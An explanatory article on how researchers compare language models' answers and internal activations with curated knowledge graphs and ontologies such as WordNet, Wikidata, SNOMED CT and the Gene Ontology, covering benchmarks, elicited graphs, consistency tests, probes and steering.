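# Do language models' internal concepts match curated knowledge graphs?

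## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

People record what belongs to what in dictionaries, classifications and databases, where the entry for "owl" points to "bird" and "bird" points to "animal". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, acquire something comparable by learning to predict text, but they store it in billions of numbers, with no entry for "owl" to look up. Researchers therefore compare the two indirectly, by questioning a model or measuring what happens inside it, and the result depends a good deal on what they count as a match.

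Here, "curated graph" means any lexical database, knowledge graph, taxonomy or ontology that people maintain. Links mean different things in different graphs, so a model's representation of a concept may match one graph but not another.

### Kinds of curated graph

WordNet is a lexical database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. For example, {board, plank} and {board, committee} are separate synsets. The main link for nouns connects a synset to its hypernym, the more general term above it. The links from "oak" lead up to tree, plant and organism. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, test such a link by asking whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". By 1995, the database had more than 90,000 word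 senses (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Most synsets carry a short dictionary gloss, but a synset mainly reminds readers of a meaning they already know.

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database of things joined by labelled links, and anyone can edit it. It had 110 million items in July 2024, according to *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024). An "instance of" link joins one item, the writer Douglas Adams, to the class human, and a "subclass of" link joins human to person. The links are different because Adams is a human, not a kind of human. Neither link has a formal definition, so editors rely on general agreement and short written descriptions. Wikidata also does not compute what follows from its links, so a user who wants every instance of "person" has to write a query that also covers the subclasses.

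The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) is built on a network of roughly 70,000 concepts called the Foundation, which Chute and Çelik (2022) describe in *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*. A concept in the Foundation may have several parents. Stomach cancer, for example, is under both cancers and gastrointestinal illnesses. Because statisticians cannot count one death twice, the organization derives lists from the Foundation in which each concept has a single parent, categories never overlap, and entries such as "other" cover whatever remains. A test that compares a language model's concepts with ICD-11 therefore has to specify whether it uses the Foundation or one of these lists.

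SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for clinical records that had over 378,000 concepts in December 2025 (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*). Each concept has an identifier (22298006 for a heart attack), human-readable names, "is a" links to broader concepts, and attributes such as the site of a disorder. A reasoner, a program that draws logical inferences, can derive further links from these links and attributes. For example, it can place a fracture of the humerus under both fractures and disorders of the upper arm (*Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures*).

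The Gene Ontology covers what gene products do, where in the cell they do it, and in which biological process. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms. The ontology has both "is a" and "part of" links, and a comparison must keep them separate because a wing, for example, is part of a bird but is not a bird.

An ontology, in the sense used here, is a curated graph with logical axioms from which a program can draw inferences. Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language, OWL. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, give this axiom:

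Arthritis ⊑ Arthropathy ⊓ ∃hasMorphology.Inflammatory

It means that every case of arthritis is a joint disease and has some inflammatory morphology. The symbol ⊑ stands for "is included in", ⊓ for "and", and ∃ for "some". OWL also makes an open-world assumption, so a missing statement is unknown, not false. If an ontology states only that paella contains chicken, a reasoner cannot determine whether paella may also contain chorizo. Marking a model wrong for a link that the ontology lacks therefore adds the assumption that missing links are false.

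### A tree with seven nodes

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, draw a small piece of WordNet that is large enough to define the main relations:

```
organism
    plant
        flower
        tree
    animal
        bird
        fish
```

One class subsumes another when every instance of the second is an instance of the first. Animal subsumes bird, because every bird is an animal. Subsumption is transitive. Since birds are animals and animals are organisms, birds are organisms. The drawing has six links, and transitivity adds four more, one from each class in the bottom row to organism.

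Subsumption is also antisymmetric, which means that two classes can include each other only if they are the same class. Every bird is an animal, so if every animal were also a bird, "bird" and "animal" would be two names for one class. Seven classes make 42 ordered pairs of different classes. Subsumption holds for ten of them and fails for 32, and ten of those 32 are the true pairs in reverse order. A model that has only learned which words occur together will tend to get these ten reversed pairs wrong.

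Any property shared by all animals also belongs to birds and fish, so a database can store it once, at "animal", and let the concepts linked below inherit it. Miller and colleagues built WordNet's nouns on this principle. A maple inherits the features of a tree, so its own entry needs only what distinguishes it from other trees.

Two classes are disjoint if they can have no instance in common. The drawing doesn't show whether bird and fish, which are both under animal, are disjoint, because classes that share a parent can overlap. A seaplane, for example, is both a watercraft and an aircraft. Disjointness has to be stated separately, and subclasses inherit it. If plant and animal are disjoint, every class under plant is disjoint from every class under animal, as Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) explain in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*. In the small tree, that one statement makes nine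 pairs of classes disjoint. Bird and fish are not one of those pairs, so under the open-world assumption a reasoner with only these facts would allow a bird that is also a fish.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Google's small open model Gemma 2B), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the update in a form that shortens to

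xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l. The attention block contributes aₗ, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block contributes fₗ, which it computes for each token separately. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. The word "bird" has many activations because its vector changes with the layer and the sentence.

To predict the next token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its last activation and that token's unembedding vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. A token's unembedding vector is the same in every sentence, which makes it easy to compare with a graph where "bird" is also a single node. The match is only approximate, because a token can have several meanings. The token "tree" has one vector for both oaks and diagrams, which WordNet puts in separate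 synsets.

Four tools recur in the research.

A probe is a simple classifier or map that researchers train to read a property from activations. They fit it on some words and test it on others. Given the activation for "owl", the probe might output "animal" or "plant". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe can also predict a quantity, such as a concept's depth in a hierarchy.

A concept vector is a direction in the model's vector space that researchers take to stand for a concept. To find one for birds, researchers commonly take the mean activation over texts about birds and subtract the mean over contrasting texts. *SLAM* (2026) builds its directions this way and cites the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level properties as directions.

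Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. This helps show whether a direction influences the output or is only correlated with it (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). On the small tree, steering cleanly from bird towards fish would change which animal the model writes about but not the probability that it writes about an animal.

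A sparse autoencoder learns to split activations into parts without using labelled data. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z, almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and each column of D is a direction called a feature. The usual training objective, given in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), penalises both poor reconstruction and too many active features. People name the features only after training, by looking at what activates them.

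### Four senses of a match

Somebody who reports that a model "knows" that birds are animals may have any of four findings in mind.

In the simplest kind of match, the model answers yes when the graph contains a link and no when the graph rules it out. This match concerns only behaviour, which *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) identifies with the probabilities a model gives to outputs, as opposed to the vectors it computes to produce them.

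A match in decodability means that a probe can recover the relation from activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, expresses the underlying idea as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

R is an internal state, z is the property, and H measures uncertainty. If flower, tree, bird and fish are equally common, the answer to "plant or animal?" contains one bit of information, and activations that always reveal the answer carry the whole bit.

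A match in geometry means that the arrangement of concept vectors reflects the structure of the graph. For example, the vector for "bird" might lie closer to the vector for "fish" than to the one for "flower", or the direction that separates birds from fish might be perpendicular to the direction for animals in general. Researchers have proposed several such patterns, and they are not equivalent.

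The most demanding kind of match is a match in use, where the model relies on the represented relation when it produces output. Being able to decode a relation from the model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, though nobody uses that information to navigate. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that extractability is necessary for use but not sufficient. A model cannot use information that its activations do not contain, but a simple probe may miss information that is there.

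An imaginary model shows how one kind of match can occur without another. It answers yes to both "Is every bird an animal?" and "Is every animal a bird?", so its answers do not match the graph. A probe can still decode "animal" without error from its activations for bird and fish, and its concept vectors form two clear clusters, plants and animals. These results are consistent because the distance from bird to animal equals the distance from animal to bird, and clusters alone cannot show which class includes the other. When a researcher deletes the direction that the probe found, the model gives the same two answers as before. It may have been responding to how often the two words occur together. The model therefore matches the graph on decodability and one kind of geometry but not on answers, and there is no evidence that it uses the decoded information to answer the questions.

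Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have redundant pathways, so a deletion that changes nothing doesn't show that the model didn't use what was removed. An edit can also make a model seem to use something it normally doesn't, by changing an answer through a route that was inactive before the intervention. Evidence for a match in use therefore always depends on which interventions researchers tried.

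### Definition, similarity and divergence

A formal definition gives conditions that are necessary and sufficient. He and colleagues take one from a food ontology:

SunflowerSeed ≡ Seed ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.HelianthusAnnuus

The sign ≡ means the statement holds in both directions. Every sunflower seed is a seed from the plant *Helianthus annuus*, and every seed from that plant is a sunflower seed. The arthritis axiom holds in only one direction, so a reasoner can use it to infer what must be true of arthritis, but not to conclude that a case is arthritis. Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, explain that SNOMED CT's curators mark this difference by labelling concepts "fully defined" or "primitive", and that reasoners infer subtypes only for fully defined concepts.

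Similarity between words, by contrast, comes in degrees, and Miller and colleagues treat it as symmetric: if x is similar to y, then y is equally similar to x. A pumpkin seed resembles a sunflower seed in most ways that would show up in a recipe, but it doesn't meet the definition of one because it comes from a different plant. A clearer example comes from mathematics, where an abelian group is a group in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference. S3, the group of all rearrangements of three objects, doesn't meet that last condition. It is a near miss, meaning that it belongs to the parent class but not to the class in question. A model could learn which words appear near "abelian group" and still wrongly count S3 as one.

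Divergence is a measured difference between how a model treats a concept and how the curated graph represents it. Each sense of a match has its own kind of divergence, and the term doesn't specify whether the model or the graph is wrong. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) offers a way to measure divergence from a model's outputs, by adding the probabilities of specific labels to get a probability for each broader category in the graph. Suppose the right label is bird, and a model gives bird 0.4, fish 0.5, and flower and tree 0.05 each. Its top choice is wrong, but animal totals 0.9. If the probabilities for fish and tree are swapped, the top choice is still wrong with the same confidence, but animal totals only 0.45. An accuracy score counts both mistakes equally, although confusing a bird with a tree diverges more from the graph, where bird and fish are both animals.

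These differences matter in practice when a model works under a constraint layer, a symbolic component (an ontology, a schema, a grammar or a logic checker) that limits or checks what the model outputs or does. Doğan and Patel-Schneider note that suitable tools can use disjointness statements to warn users who try to put an object into two disjoint classes. A constraint layer can use the same statements to reject model output that labels one creature both a bird and a fish. But this check applies only to the labels it receives, so it can't catch a model that consistently classifies whales as fish.

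## Do models answer as curated graphs say they should?

The simplest way to compare a language model with a curated graph is to turn the graph's links into questions and grade the answers. Models since about 2023 correctly answer most questions about which class includes which. They do worse when a question needs more inference or when several answers have to agree. A correct answer may also come from memorized wording.

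### From axioms to questions

OntoLAMA, a 2023 benchmark by He and colleagues, tests whether models' answers agree with the subclass axioms of four ontologies: Schema.org (a general vocabulary for web pages), DOID (human diseases), FoodOn (food) and the Gene Ontology. Each axiom C ⊑ D becomes an inference from "x is a C" to "x is a D". The model is given a line such as "It is a sunflower seed? ___, it is a seed", and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" in the gap.

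In the atomic version of the task, both classes have names. In the complex version, one of them is a logical expression, which a program first translates into English. For example, Meat ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.Cattle becomes "meat that derives from some cattle".

The test also needs false pairs, but under the open-world assumption a missing link doesn't make a pair false. He and colleagues therefore assume that two classes are disjoint if an axiom declaring them disjoint would still allow both to have instances, and if no named class is under both. From the pairs that meet both conditions, they choose some at random and some siblings, such as bird and fish, as harder cases. This rule excludes every reversed true pair, such as "every animal is a bird", because bird counts as being under both bird and animal. The atomic task therefore doesn't penalize a model for treating subclass links as working in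 both directions.

The main model was RoBERTa-large, released in 2019, which fills in missing words. The table gives its average accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

| Training examples per answer | Schema.org | DOID | FoodOn | Gene Ontology | FoodOn (complex) | Gene Ontology (complex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 56.9 |
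| 32 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| 128 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 |

With no examples, RoBERTa-large did little better than guessing, and its score depended heavily on how He and colleagues phrased the question. It improved quickly when trained on examples, but training changes the model's weights, so the later scores could reflect what it learned from the examples rather than what it already knew. They also gave the same 128 examples per answer to a classifier that used word2vec, an older method with one fixed vector per word. It reached only 66 to 73% on the atomic tasks, so the examples alone do not explain RoBERTa's scores.

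### Remembering a link and reasoning from it

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the link or because it can't draw a conclusion from it. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested for these two causes separately in BERT and RoBERTa models. The tests used the 783 classes of DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia, and 50 properties. To test memory, they asked models to complete sentences such as "Person is a ___". The best model, a version of BERT, ranked a correct superclass first in 37.9% of cases, compared with 8.1% for a baseline that guessed the most frequent answers.

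To test reasoning, the researchers replaced names with meaningless vectors so that the models could not just recall the conclusion. Each model was told that X is a person and had to conclude that X is an animal. The link from person to animal was sometimes in the prompt, sometimes only in the model's memory, and sometimes in neither. Models did better when the link was only in memory than when it was in neither place, so they were using some stored knowledge. They did best when the prompt stated the link, but the prompt then also contained the answer, so a model could score well by repeating a word from it.

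Wu and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with 20 options per question. It chose the right superclass 83.6% of the time. On the reasoning questions, it scored 97.1% when the prompt stated the link, 82.8% when the prompt left out the link but the model had shown it knew it, and 13.5% when the link was neither stated nor known. So most of its failures on these one-step inferences came from missing links. The test was fairly easy, though, because the 19 wrong options were random and many would have been simple to rule out.

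### Newer benchmarks and other kinds of axiom

*OntoURL* (2025) is much larger, with 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies in eight domains. Its 15 tasks cover understanding, reasoning and learning. The models tested did well on understanding but struggled with the other two, so GPT-3.5's high scores on one-step inferences do not extend to ontological reasoning in general.

Most tests concentrate on subclass links, but *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) introduced OntoAxiom, a benchmark that covers five kinds of ontology axiom: subclass, disjointness, subproperty, domain and range. The last three concern properties. In an example from Wu and colleagues, "member of sports team" is a subproperty of "member of". Its domain is person, because only people can be members of a team in this sense, and its range is sports team.

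Subclass links appear to be the easiest. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (Mishra, Meena and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on axiom identification as showing that models do significantly better on these links than on domain, range and disjointness. The paper's own system, an entry in a 2026 competition on building ontologies from text, used the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When it extended a partial ontology, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.854 out of 1 on taxonomic links, but it extracted no other relations. Mishra and colleagues attribute the missing relations to the task's closed, mostly taxonomic list of permitted relations, so their absence is weak evidence of what the model knows.

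GPT-3.5 showed no such gap in Wu and colleagues' test, where it scored 86.7% on domains and 83.6% on superclasses. But the test had only 30 domain questions, and choosing from a list is easier than working out which axioms an ontology should contain. Marking can also make some axioms look harder than they are. Wu and colleagues accept only "person" as the domain of "member of sports team", so they would mark "animal" wrong even though every team member is an animal in their graph. A model can also lose marks for correct disjointness statements that the ontology lacks.

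Models can get even subclass links wrong when they have to propose them. *FoodTaxo* (2025), which used language models to generate food taxonomies, reports that a model sometimes took "parent" to mean "similar" and suggested related foods, even after careful instructions. Naming pumpkin seed as the parent of sunflower seed would be an example of this mistake.

### Asking a model to write its own graph

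A benchmark can only test knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. In knowledge elicitation, researchers avoid this limit by having a model write its own graph, which they then compare with existing ones. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, a graph of what GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, produces when asked for facts.

The researchers began with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, such as the university where Bush worked, and the researchers asked about each of those in turn. They repeated this to a depth of ten layers, which took 18 days and cost about $14,000. A program then merged relations and classes with similar names, reducing about 220,000 classes to 32,000. The result was 100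 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

Hu and colleagues used an automated method to check 1,000 random triples against web search results. It judged 75.5% true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true. They also found that 43% of the subjects appear in Wikidata, but this does not show whether Wikidata has the same facts about them. The model did not necessarily invent the subjects missing from Wikidata, because web searches confirmed that 85.3% of the subjects exist, and Wikidata has gaps and errors.

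The classes in such a graph are less reliable than its facts about individuals might suggest. An earlier version used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which drafted a high-level taxonomy and then placed existing classes in it one at a time, starting with the most general. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second model judged only 64% of the resulting subclass links correct. Placing thousands of classes in one hierarchy is much harder than choosing a superclass from 20 options.

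Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that the newer graph's categories did not match its contents. The taxonomy the model drafted gave science, technology, engineering and mathematics the same rank as the arts and humanities, but about 84% of a sample of 1,000 entities belonged under the arts and humanities.

Ghosh and colleagues also found many one-way links where the relation should be symmetric. For example, only 16% of spouse triples appeared in both directions. To check whether the missing links were absent only because the model hadn't been prompted for them, they asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of them. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and invented an answer in the rest. The model can therefore state a relation in one direction and fail to produce it in the other. The same could happen with subclass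 links. A model that correctly says an owl is a bird might still omit "owl" from a list of birds.

Each triple in a graph like this shows that the model can produce a statement in response to a particular prompt. A missing triple shows much less about the model's internals, because the model might have produced it under a different prompt or on another attempt. In the 2024 study, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. Most runs fell into two groups, one averaging 21 triples and the other 38. In the group averaging 21, the average overlap between runs was about two-thirds, counting only exact matches.

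Some errors also come from the processing rather than the model. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples they could not verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. Nine had dubious relations, probably because the program had merged relations with different meanings. For example, it merged "founder" with "founder of", which made a one-way relation look symmetric. The method uses only the model's output text, so it cannot show whether GPT-4.1 represents "person" as one concept or as many separate facts about people.

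### Contradictory answers

Two facts in a curated graph can imply a third, but a model's answers may agree with the first two and contradict the third. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model. It answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet.

Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how often a model's answer about a class contradicted its answer about a member of that class, in six languages. They chose 35 classes and 2,396 well-known members, and wrote down properties that every member should inherit. For example, they might ask a model whether rivers contain water and then whether the Seine does.

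Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, gave contradictory answers in 0.13% of cases in English, 1.86% in German and 14.69% in Hindi. For an older model, Claude 1 Instant, the rate was 3.36% in English and 36.5% in Hindi, and for the open model XGLM-7.5B it was above 30% in all six languages. In a graph such as Wikidata, a class is a single item with labels in many languages, so its members inherit the same properties whatever the language of the question. The results suggest that these models either lacked a single hierarchy shared across languages or did not use it consistently.

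Factual answers also varied by language. On more than 88,000 questions about well-known entities, Claude 3 Sonnet's English answers conflicted with its French ones in about 21% of cases and with its Hindi ones in about 44%. Arora and colleagues machine-translated the questions, so translation errors may explain some of the conflicts. They also trained XGLM-4.5B on made-up facts and tested whether it could use them in another language. Facts learned in English led to conflicting answers in 58.6% of cases in German and 74.4% in Hindi, which uses a different script. These models are old, and the rates may be much lower in models from late 2026.

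Another kind of contradiction is a cycle. If a model's answers imply that every A is a B, every B is a C and every C is an A, transitivity makes all three the same class, even though each answer may look reasonable by itself. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) proposes measuring this by the smallest share of links whose removal would break every cycle. Suppose a model gives the six links of the small tree from organism to fish, plus a seventh that makes animal a kind of bird. Removing that link breaks the cycle, so the score is 1/7, or about 14%. The paper tests models on time, space and kinship, so its results do not show how common cycles are in taxonomies.

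*End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes OLLM, a system that builds taxonomies from Wikipedia articles and removes some of the cycles in them. OLLM generates a small hierarchy for each article and then combines them. It deletes any link from a class to itself, and where two classes point to each other, it keeps the more frequent link. For example, if the hierarchies for 40 articles put bird under animal and those for three put animal under bird, OLLM keeps only the first link. This step does not remove cycles of three or more classes, though later steps that delete rare links may do so. Lo and colleagues also note that Wikipedia's own categories may contain cycles, so a model trained to reproduce them could be copying the source correctly when it produces a cycle.

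### Remembered wording

Sentences like "An owl is a bird" are common, and a model can learn to complete them from repetition without having a general concept of birds. Lo and colleagues describe Hearst patterns, fixed phrases that reveal class membership. A simple program that searches for "[noun] such as [noun]" will find "dogs such as chihuahuas" and record that chihuahuas are dogs, although it has no other information about either. Names can also reveal the answer. Someone who knows little biology can guess that heart valve morphogenesis is a kind of morphogenesis.

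Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the wording by comparing two kinds of inference about properties. In one, the prompt used the same name for the property as the correct answer. In the other, it used a paraphrase, such as "is a player at" for "member of sports team". They measured how highly the model ranked the right answer, under three conditions that varied how much of the other premise it had. BERT-base scored between 23 and 49% lower with paraphrases, depending on the condition. RoBERTa-base also did worse in two conditions but improved in the third. The two kinds of inference differ in more than their wording, so paraphrase may not explain the whole drop.

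Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave models the names of concepts and asked for their identifiers. This tests memory, because the identifiers cannot be worked out from the names. The Gene Ontology's identifier for "kidney development", for example, is GO:0001822. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, was right for 37% of codes in ICD-10 (the predecessor of ICD-11), 13% in the Gene Ontology, about 1% in the anatomy ontology Uberon, and under 1% in a sample from Wikidata. On ICD-10, 30% of its errors were codes that do not exist.

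To find out why models remembered some identifiers and not others, Bombieri and colleagues counted the web pages that contained both a concept's name and its identifier. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by this count. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between a group's frequency and the model's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10, where 1 would mean identical orderings. In some of the most frequent Gene Ontology groups, GPT-4 got every identifier right. These results suggest the models learned identifiers mainly from pages that mention them and not from the ontology files, which list every concept equally.

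The audit of GPT-4.1's graph seems to show the opposite, since the accuracy of its triples stayed about the same as the entities became more obscure. But the model generated those triples itself, so it could omit facts it would have gotten wrong. Bombieri and colleagues asked about every concept in the Gene Ontology, including those that hardly appear online. Their result also concerns arbitrary codes, and a model that can't give the code for kidney development could still correctly classify kidney development as a kind of organ development.

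They also wanted a way to recognise memorised answers without counting web pages. Their measure, prediction invariance, is

PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of times they ask the question and U is the number of different answers. If a model gives three different answers in 11 attempts, PI is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. They varied the attempts in three ways: by repeating the prompt exactly, by changing the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and by asking in five languages.

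Exact repetition was uninformative because, with randomness turned off, the models usually repeated their wrong answers too. The other two methods worked better. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between a group's average stability and its accuracy was 0.95 when the temperature changed and 0.85 when the language changed. Each group's figures are averages over 20 concepts, so the correlations do not show how far to trust a stable answer about any one concept. For subclass questions, stability also would not show whether a model had memorised "an owl is a bird" or inferred it from what it knew about owls, since it could give the same answer every time in either case.

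## Can class membership be read from a model's activations?

Researchers fit probes to a model's activations and test whether the probes recover a knowledge graph's links. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one method assigns about three-quarters of test items to the right parent class. Editing the activations along the directions this method uses changes the model's answer less often, and in some cases hardly ever.

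### Distance and direction

Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to study grammar. It looks for a linear map under which distances between words match distances in a tree. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two words, the probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The square comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose each of the six links in the seven-node tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Bird and flower are four links apart, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

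To capture which way a link runs, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, add direction. Their probe learns a prototype vector pᵣ for each type of relation r and scores a possible link by the cosine

cos(B(hᵢ − hⱼ), pᵣ)

The cosine is 1 when the difference between the two activations points along pᵣ and −1 when it points the opposite way. Swapping the two entities reverses the sign, so the probe can distinguish "x is greater than y" from "y is greater than x".

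The researchers described small graphs to a model in words, covering the order of variables, objects on a grid, people helping or following each other, family trees and metro maps. Such descriptions tend to mention related entities close together, which a probe could exploit. To prevent this, the researchers ended each prompt with a list of the entities in a fixed order and read the activations there. They trained the probe on 30 graphs per domain and tested it on 50 others.

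In the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances. For relation types, the correlation was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Both correlations were near zero in the same network with random weights, so the structure came from training. Scores fell as graphs grew, and for metro maps and social interactions the relation-type score dropped by more than half when a graph gained two entities. New entity names lowered scores more than new wording for the relations did.

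These graphs existed only in the prompt, so the results concern how a model keeps track of new facts, not what it learned about owls. The same is true of *Investigating Representation Universality*, which found a tree-like subspace for family trees described in the prompt and confirmed in five models that this subspace affects answers.

A class hierarchy also fits this code badly. If "is a" always had the same direction and length, bird and fish would both be the same step from animal and so would occupy the same point, even though they are two links apart in the hierarchy. Diego-Simón and colleagues had a similar problem with "sibling of", which can link one person to several others, and gave that relation no direction of its own.

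### Links learned in training

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) probed for links that a model can only have learned in training. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonym, antonym, hypernym and its reverse, hyponym) and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained a linear classifier to predict the relation from the averaged activations. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

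At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly classified 75% of hypernym pairs and 84% of hyponym pairs, where guessing among the five classes would score about 20%. In Pythia-70M, which is less than a hundredth of the size, it correctly classified 54% and 58%. The probe may have relied on how general each word is rather than on the link between the two. "Animal" is more general than "beagle", and that difference could often be enough to tell whether the second word is above or below the first in the hierarchy. Diera and Scherp also removed the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most to the probe, but they measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output.

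Another approach treats a relation as a function from the subject's activation to the object's. According to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Hernandez and colleagues showed in 2023 that an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, can often approximate this function. For "capital city of", one map would take the vector for Paris to that for France, and the vector for Cairo to that for Egypt. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linearly decodable attributes in five models, and again on a benchmark built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The signal was considerably weaker in the input embeddings than in middle and late layers, which suggests that the models add much of this information as they process the word.

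### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) adapts the affine map to hierarchies. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), uses a separate map for each domain and each level, so one map goes from city to country and another from country to region. LHE also handles names that span several tokens, which the geometric method of Park and colleagues cannot.

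Take "Osaka" and its parent "Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, s is the activation at layer 12 for the last token of "Osaka", and o is the average activation at layer 21 over the tokens of "Japan". The model gets from s to o by a complicated nonlinear function F, which LHE approximates as

R(s) = Ws + b

To find W, the researchers compute the Jacobian of F for each training example. This is a matrix that records how much each number in o would change after a small change in each number in s. Close to an example sᵢ with Jacobian Jᵢ,

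F(s) ≈ Jᵢs + (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

W is the average of the Jacobians and b is the average of the constant terms. Eight examples are enough for each map because the Jacobians come from the model's own computation, whereas an ordinary probe would have to learn the whole map from labels.

The next step runs the map backwards, from a parent to the kind of activation its children should have:

R†(o) = W†(o − b)

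W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, an approximate inverse that keeps only the k strongest directions of W. Inverting the weak directions would magnify noise. The researchers apply R† to the activations of each parent, average the results and scale the average to length 1. This gives each parent, such as "part of Japan" or "part of China", a vector v. To classify a new child with activation a, they choose the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with a.

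They also use these vectors for steering. To move Paris from France to Germany, they edit the activation h of the last token of "Paris" at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

The constant β sets the edit's strength, and multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps the edit in proportion to the activation's size. An edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

The five domains are locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The researchers split each tree just below its root. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. The parent vector for "part of Japan" still requires activations for Japan, so only the map has to generalise to a new part of the tree.

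On Llama 3.1 8B, LHE had an average accuracy of 0.75 and an average steering success of 0.56. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 0.55 and 0.35, even though the researchers trained it on part of the test data because it cannot predict labels absent from its training data. Averaging the activations of each parent's children gave 0.40 and 0.16.

The table compares four models on items that all of them had answered correctly. Each cell gives accuracy, then steering success.

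| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

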